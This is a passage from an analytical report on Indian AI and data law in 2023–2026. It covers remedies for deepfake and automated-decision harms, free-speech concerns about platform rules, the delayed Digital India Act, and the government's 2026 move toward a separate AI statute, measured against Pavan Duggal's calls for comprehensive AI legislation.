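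Even if he had used private recordings, the act would not entitle her to any money. Section 34 sends penalties to the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. The Data Protection Board can refer a dispute to mediation, where a company might agree to pay. However, section 39 bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Board can decide.

Duggal is right about the lack of remedies here, and the act will also remove an existing one. When section 44(2) takes effect in May 2027, it will delete section 43A of the IT Act. Someone whose bank leaks her medical or financial data will then lose her statutory claim to compensation, while the government collects the penalty.

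If the company that developed the cloning tool runs it as an online service, the 2026 rules may require it to block deceptive impersonations, depending on whether it is an intermediary. Policy Circle's *Why AI deepfakes regulation in India will fall short* objected that the draft rules stretched that term to cover everyone in the AI industry. The main consequence of a breach would be the loss of a safe harbour that the company may never have had. If the fraudster downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, its developer may not be providing any service that the rules could cover.

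The adviser could sue the developer for negligence, but she would have to persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty of care. Consumer law can cover AI that a customer buys as a product or service, according to *TMT 2025* (Chandan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), but that is unlikely to help her because she never bought the tool. The developer would probably escape liability unless it knowingly helped the fraudster.

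### A harmful decision with no unlawful content

If a bank's automated system wrongly rates the adviser a bad credit risk and the bank refuses her a loan, there is no content to remove or label, and safe harbour is irrelevant. The IT Act offers her almost no help unless someone also tampered with her data or failed to secure it.

The data protection act will help a little from May 2027. Section 8 requires a company to ensure that personal data it is likely to use for a decision about someone is complete, accurate and consistent, and people will be able to have errors corrected. This helps if a bank recorded someone's income wrongly, but not if the data are right and the model treats people from their district unfairly. The home ministry told a parliamentary committee that the act brings "transparency in automated decision-making", but the act does not give people a right to an explanation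 or a human review.

Sector rules fill part of the gap. If a stockbroker's AI tool caused a client a loss, SEBI's rule would make the broker responsible, whoever built the tool. SEBI has thus settled, for one industry and without a new statute, the question of liability that Duggal wants an AI law to answer. In banking, a committee of the central bank produced the principles behind the seven sutras, but these principles do not give a borrower who is refused a loan a legal claim. Many employers and landlords have no comparable regulator. If a government department refused a person a benefit, she could rely on the constitution's guarantee of equality, but only if she found out how the department had made its decision.

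The case for legislation is therefore strongest for automated decisions. A short statute could extend SEBI's approach to every organisation that uses AI for important decisions, and give people a right to know the reasons for those decisions.

### The risk to free speech

Critics of India's platform rules worry about giving the government more power over speech. SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* says the 2026 rules raise questions of due process because they shorten deadlines and expand officials' power to order removals. A platform with two hours to judge a video has good reason to delete satire or genuine news footage when in doubt. The rules add to this incentive by assuring platforms that they will not lose safe harbour for removing content in compliance with the rules. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* raises a separate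 concern about disclosing users' identities, since a politician could allege impersonation to unmask a critic.

More officials are also gaining the power to send notices. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification for this purpose in May, and the Delhi Home Department (2026) followed in June. In its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*, the Global Network Initiative objects that another set of draft rules lacks adequate legal safeguards and transparency requirements.

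A broad AI law could make the threat to speech worse, because Duggal's proposed authority would have power over the systems that choose what people see on social networks and the chatbots that answer their political questions. But the powers that critics object to already exist, and the ministry created many of them through rules, without a new act of Parliament. A statute could limit those powers by defining unlawful content narrowly and requiring reasons for decisions and an independent appeal. The worry about speech is therefore a reason to oppose broad powers whether they come from rules or a statute, but it doesn't favor keeping the existing law.

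Duggal does not answer this worry in his interview with The Interview World or in the September remarks that Chundawat reported, where he asks for more legal force without discussing who might misuse it. The objection applies more to some parts of his plan than to others. Liability for a wrongly refused loan hardly affects speech, but his national authority would need tight limits.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

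*Regulation By Injunction* (Verma and Luthra, 2026) observes that AI cases reached Indian courts before there was settled Indian law on how to govern AI. Court judgments would show whether the problem is weak enforcement or missing law, though orders to remove a fake are less informative than claims for money. Duggal is wrong about remedies for deepfakes if ordinary victims start winning compensation from platforms and AI developers within a reasonable time. If courts dismiss their claims because no one owed them a duty, better enforcement can't help, and Parliament would have to create the duty.

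The ministry could settle much of the argument about compliance by publishing its records of how quickly platforms remove impersonations, how many removals they later reverse, and how many deepfake cases under section 66D end in conviction. The number of reversals would also help to measure the harm to speech. Labelling is easier to test, because researchers could upload harmless synthetic videos to the large networks and count how many are labelled.

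A regulator will learn much less about automated decisions from complaint figures, because people often don't know that software refused them. It would have to sample refusals by lenders and employers, check how many were wrong, and find out whether anyone corrected them.

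## The delayed consultation and the turn to a separate AI law

The Digital India Act could have filled some of the gaps in Indian law on AI, but no draft has appeared. By late 2025 the plan had stalled, and in mid-2026 the government turned to a separate AI law. By early December 2026 it had not published a draft of that law either.

### The missed dates

In April 2022 Chandrasekhar promised that work on the Act would begin "very soon", according to Tech Observer's *Digital India Act to encompass modern digital ecosystem and cyberspace needs*. Frontline reported that a draft was expected first in May 2022 and later in December 2022. After the Bengaluru consultation on 9 March 2023, Chandrasekhar told the news agency PTI that the draft would probably come out in April, followed by 45 to 60 days of public consultation, NDTV reported. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted in May that the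 draft had not appeared.

The ministry held its second consultation in Mumbai on 23 May 2023, and The Leaflet then expected a draft in the first week of June. In Mumbai, Chandrasekhar said the Act would regulate AI through the "prism of user harm". The consultations also indicated that high-risk AI might include systems that create deepfakes. Chandrasekhar wanted to respond to new problems through regulations, to avoid the "painful process" of legislating every time. The government's Digital India (2024) website dates its notice of the Mumbai event 2 July 2024, but the notice cannot refer to a later round held on that date, because it describes Chandrasekhar as a minister and he had left office by then.

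No draft had appeared by the end of June 2023. In August, Chandrasekhar told Parliament in a written answer that the government publishes proposed legislation for comment after formulating it (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2023). In late November, two senior officials blamed the delay on a lack of proper consultation and thought the bill would probably have to wait until after the 2024 general election (Kumar, 2023, *Digital India bill after '24 polls*).

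Chandrasekhar confirmed this on 6 December 2023. "We have the draft ready", he said, but the prime minister wanted extensive consultation on every digital law and there was not enough time for that before the election. *Digital India Act Unlikely To Be In Place Before Next General Election* (Outlook Business, 2023) also quotes him calling the Act "a work in progress", so the draft may not have been complete.

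The election ended in June 2024, so lack of time before it could no longer explain the delay. Later that year the government was reportedly focusing on a Digital India Act instead of a new broadcasting bill (BW Marketing World, *No New Draft For Broadcasting Bill, MIB Confirms*, 2024). But in November the law firm PSA wrote that the ministry had released no draft and that the Act was "not close to being implemented". In January 2025 Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said that existing law on AI and intermediaries was satisfactory for now (Grover, *Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*, 2025). By December 2025 the Act was still "stalled", according to a headline by Singh (2025). That month the government's Digital India website still carried an old headline that the draft "is ready, will be out soon".

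The ministry has not explained why it did not publish the draft after the election. One likely reason is that it could already get much of the flexibility Chandrasekhar wanted by amending the rules under the IT Act, as it did for deepfakes in February 2026. That route also avoided a fight in Parliament over safe harbour.

### Duggal's complaint about slow progress

Duggal is not known to have commented on the consultations or the delay to the Act, but he has criticised India's slow progress on AI in general. On 20 May 2026 he listed the government's AI summit, the IT rules and the seven sutras, and said "that is not enough", according to The Tribune. He said India needed to "really wake up to the potential of AI".

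At a summit in India in June 2026, Duggal said the country urgently needed a comprehensive AI law and had to move beyond fragmented regulation, The Week (2026) reported. Other speakers also called for a dedicated legal framework. Their agreement is weak evidence of wider opinion, because Duggal chaired the summit and his law firm and his Artificial Intelligence Law Hub helped to organise it.

These remarks do not show that Duggal regrets the delay to the Digital India Act. Someone who wants a dedicated AI law might welcome the delay, because a broad statute with a short chapter on AI would have given the government a reason not to write a separate one.

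### Whether the delay did harm

Two days after Chandrasekhar announced the delay, Laha Roy (2023) collected the views of lawyers and businesses in *Delay in Digital India Act worries stakeholders; cybersecurity, big tech dominance concerns*. Nikhil Varma, a lawyer, thought the delay could leave public and private systems exposed to cyberattacks. Kunal Sharma of the law firm Singhania & Co said it left children and other vulnerable people without protection online and let the largest technology companies keep their "unchecked influence". News publishers had hoped the Act would make those companies share revenue with them. Others expected the lack of predictable rules to deter investment.

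The record since then supports the worry about children fairly well. The 2023 slides proposed age checks for addictive technology. According to Nadkarni's August column in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), members of Parliament were still proposing such checks in their own bills in the summer of 2026, and Parliament was not expected to take up any of them. The data protection act's rules on children's data had not fully taken effect either. A Digital India Act passed in 2024 would still have needed detailed rules, but the ministry could have finished them by now.

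The evidence on cyberattacks is less clear. Nadkarni cites an IBM report that put the average cost of a data breach in India at a record ₹255 million in 2026, up 15.9% in a year. It found that breaches cost an average of ₹213 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security, and ₹316 million at those that used none. Only 32% of the organisations surveyed used them extensively. The difference in cost may partly reflect other differences between the organisations, but it suggests that many could reduce their losses without waiting for a new law. India already had rules on reporting cyber incidents.

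Investors have not obviously stayed away. Multinational companies had 2,117 technology and service centres in India in the 2026 financial year, and the centres had revenues of $98.4 billion, according to an industry report cited in Nadkarni's July column. These figures cannot show how much more companies would have invested under a clearer law.

The complaint about unpredictable rules has held up better. In March 2024 the ministry told AI companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then backed down about two weeks later after industry objected. Pattanaik uses this episode to argue that rules issued by a single ministry, without a vote in Parliament, are as easy to reverse as to issue. In mid-2026 the ministry gave WhatsApp three days to explain why a new username feature should not attract action under section 79, and asked it to delay the feature's launch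 in India. Companies can't easily anticipate either intervention. A statute could reduce this uncertainty, but the Digital India Act might not have, because the ministry planned to leave much of the detail to later rules.

Kunal Sharma was mistaken to warn that the delay could put India in breach of a World Trade Organization agreement on e-commerce. In December 2023, countries were still negotiating that agreement, and India had stayed out of the talks.

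Others defended the delay. Adhvith Dhuddu, an investor who runs a creative technology agency, thought the government might need more time because generative AI was changing so fast. Aviral Kapoor, a lawyer, cited the prime minister's insistence on wide consultation.

Dhuddu had a reasonable point in 2023. ChatGPT was only a year old, and a law finished then would probably have included little on AI agents. But the government does not seem to have used the extra time to write better AI rules for the Act. Thirteen months later Krishnan was content with existing law, and when the ministry acted on deepfakes, it amended the old rules.

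Kapoor's argument has held up less well. In November 2024, PSA described continuing talks with experts and other stakeholders, but no further public consultation is known to have followed the one in Mumbai. If the draft was ready in December 2023, the ministry could have published it and started the consultation the prime minister wanted, even if Parliament could not vote on it until after the election.

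### The complaint about secrecy

Tejasi Panjiar and Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation complained in Frontline in March 2023 that the ministry had opened a consultation without a draft bill or a white paper, and had named examples of user harm without sharing its assessment of them. They wanted the ministry to publish the comments it received, let others respond to them, and follow India's 2014 policy on consultation before legislation, which gives the public at least 30 days to comment. SaveOurPrivacy added that many reported details of the bill came from unnamed sources, so readers could not tell which were reliable.

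Chandrasekhar presented the early start as a strength. He tweeted that this was the first time in India that public consultation on a new law had begun with its goals and design principles, according to ThePrint's *Govt held first public consultation on proposed Digital India Act*. His view has some merit, because people have more influence over a law before officials have committed to a text, and the ministry released its slides the day after the Bengaluru event.

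But the foundation was right that talking about principles is no substitute for showing people the draft, whether or not the delay was justified. By December 2023 the minister was describing a finished draft that outsiders could not read. They could not check whether it kept safe harbour, how it defined high-risk AI, or whether the ministry had listened to anyone in Bengaluru or Mumbai.

### The government's change of course

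In early 2026 the government still did not plan a separate AI law. It had told the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025 that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). On 13 April 2026 it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Khaitan & Co (2026) saw this as consistent with the government's preference for doing without an AI statute.

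Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, changed that position on 11 June. He told PTI that India needed a new AI-specific law because "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. On 3 July Krishnan said "the time is getting right", according to The Pioneer, but he would not say when a law might come. On 9 July he said the ministry would begin talks with different groups and start drafting. In August Nadkarni wrote that the law's form, scope and relationship to existing statutes were not yet known.

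New cyber risks are a more likely cause of the timing than the age of the IT Act, which was just as out of date in December 2025. EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw gave no reason beyond the Act's age when he spoke about the law in October. In early June the Reserve Bank of India gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against the most advanced AI. One of its deputy governors said the government was occupied with models of the same class as Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for its hacking ability. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, also linked the plan for a law to cyber threats and deepfakes.

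Some possible contents emerged in July. Ojha (2026) reported in Business Standard's Hindi edition that the government was reviewing safe harbour, the liability of AI companies and rights over data, and might also require companies to follow a risk framework when launching new AI services in India. That duty would be firmer than anything in the 2023 slides.

The government has not settled how current law treats chatbots. In the parliamentary session that began on 20 July, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told Parliament that a chatbot's status as an intermediary depends on the nature of the service and the functions the AI performs. So AI companies still can't be sure whether they have safe harbour.

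On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists its planned subjects, including safety, deepfakes, user harm, cybersecurity and psychological disorders. On 23 October he said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). By then he was promising the paper only in the "coming weeks".

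The ministry also missed the October deadline. On 6 December, the Hindustan Times article *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had cited developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay, which came amid global concern about AI and encryption.

The ministry's reason for the delay is close to the one Dhuddu suggested in 2023, but it is a weaker reason to delay a consultation paper than to delay a statute. A consultation paper does not bind anyone, and the ministry could use it to ask how the law should treat the new models. AI will probably keep changing quickly, so waiting for it to settle could delay the law indefinitely.

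A proper paper would still improve on the 2023 process by giving the public the kind of document Panjiar and Waghre had asked for. The ministry would also need to publish the responses and then the draft bill.

The government is not known to have formally dropped the Digital India Act. In July, Nadkarni thought the AI law might become part of the long-delayed overhaul of the IT Act. But so far the government has dealt with parts of the 2023 plan separately, through the data protection act, the 2026 IT rules and its review of safe harbour. If the AI law also goes ahead on its own, the government will have less reason to revive the larger Act.

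### How far the new plan matches Duggal's demands

The government now agrees with Duggal on his main demand, a dedicated AI law. Its list of subjects also overlaps with his calls for action on deepfakes, user harm and the liability of AI companies. This does not show that he influenced the decision, since other lawyers and commentators also wanted an AI law and the government had its own reasons to act, such as the new cyber risks.

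The details match much less closely. The AI Governance and Economic Group partly meets his February 2026 request for a body to bring together work spread across ministries, but it coordinates policy and is not the authority he wants for holding algorithms to account. The review of data rights might or might not lead to a requirement to store Indians' data in India. Vaishnaw's reported list of subjects for the paper omits compensation for victims and rules for AI agents.

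Duggal and Vaishnaw may also disagree about how much to rely on companies. Vaishnaw said in October that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for AI risks and that law alone could not regulate AI. Duggal would agree if this meant that companies should pay for the harm they cause. But if Vaishnaw meant that they should mostly police themselves, the new law could repeat what Duggal dislikes about the voluntary guidelines.
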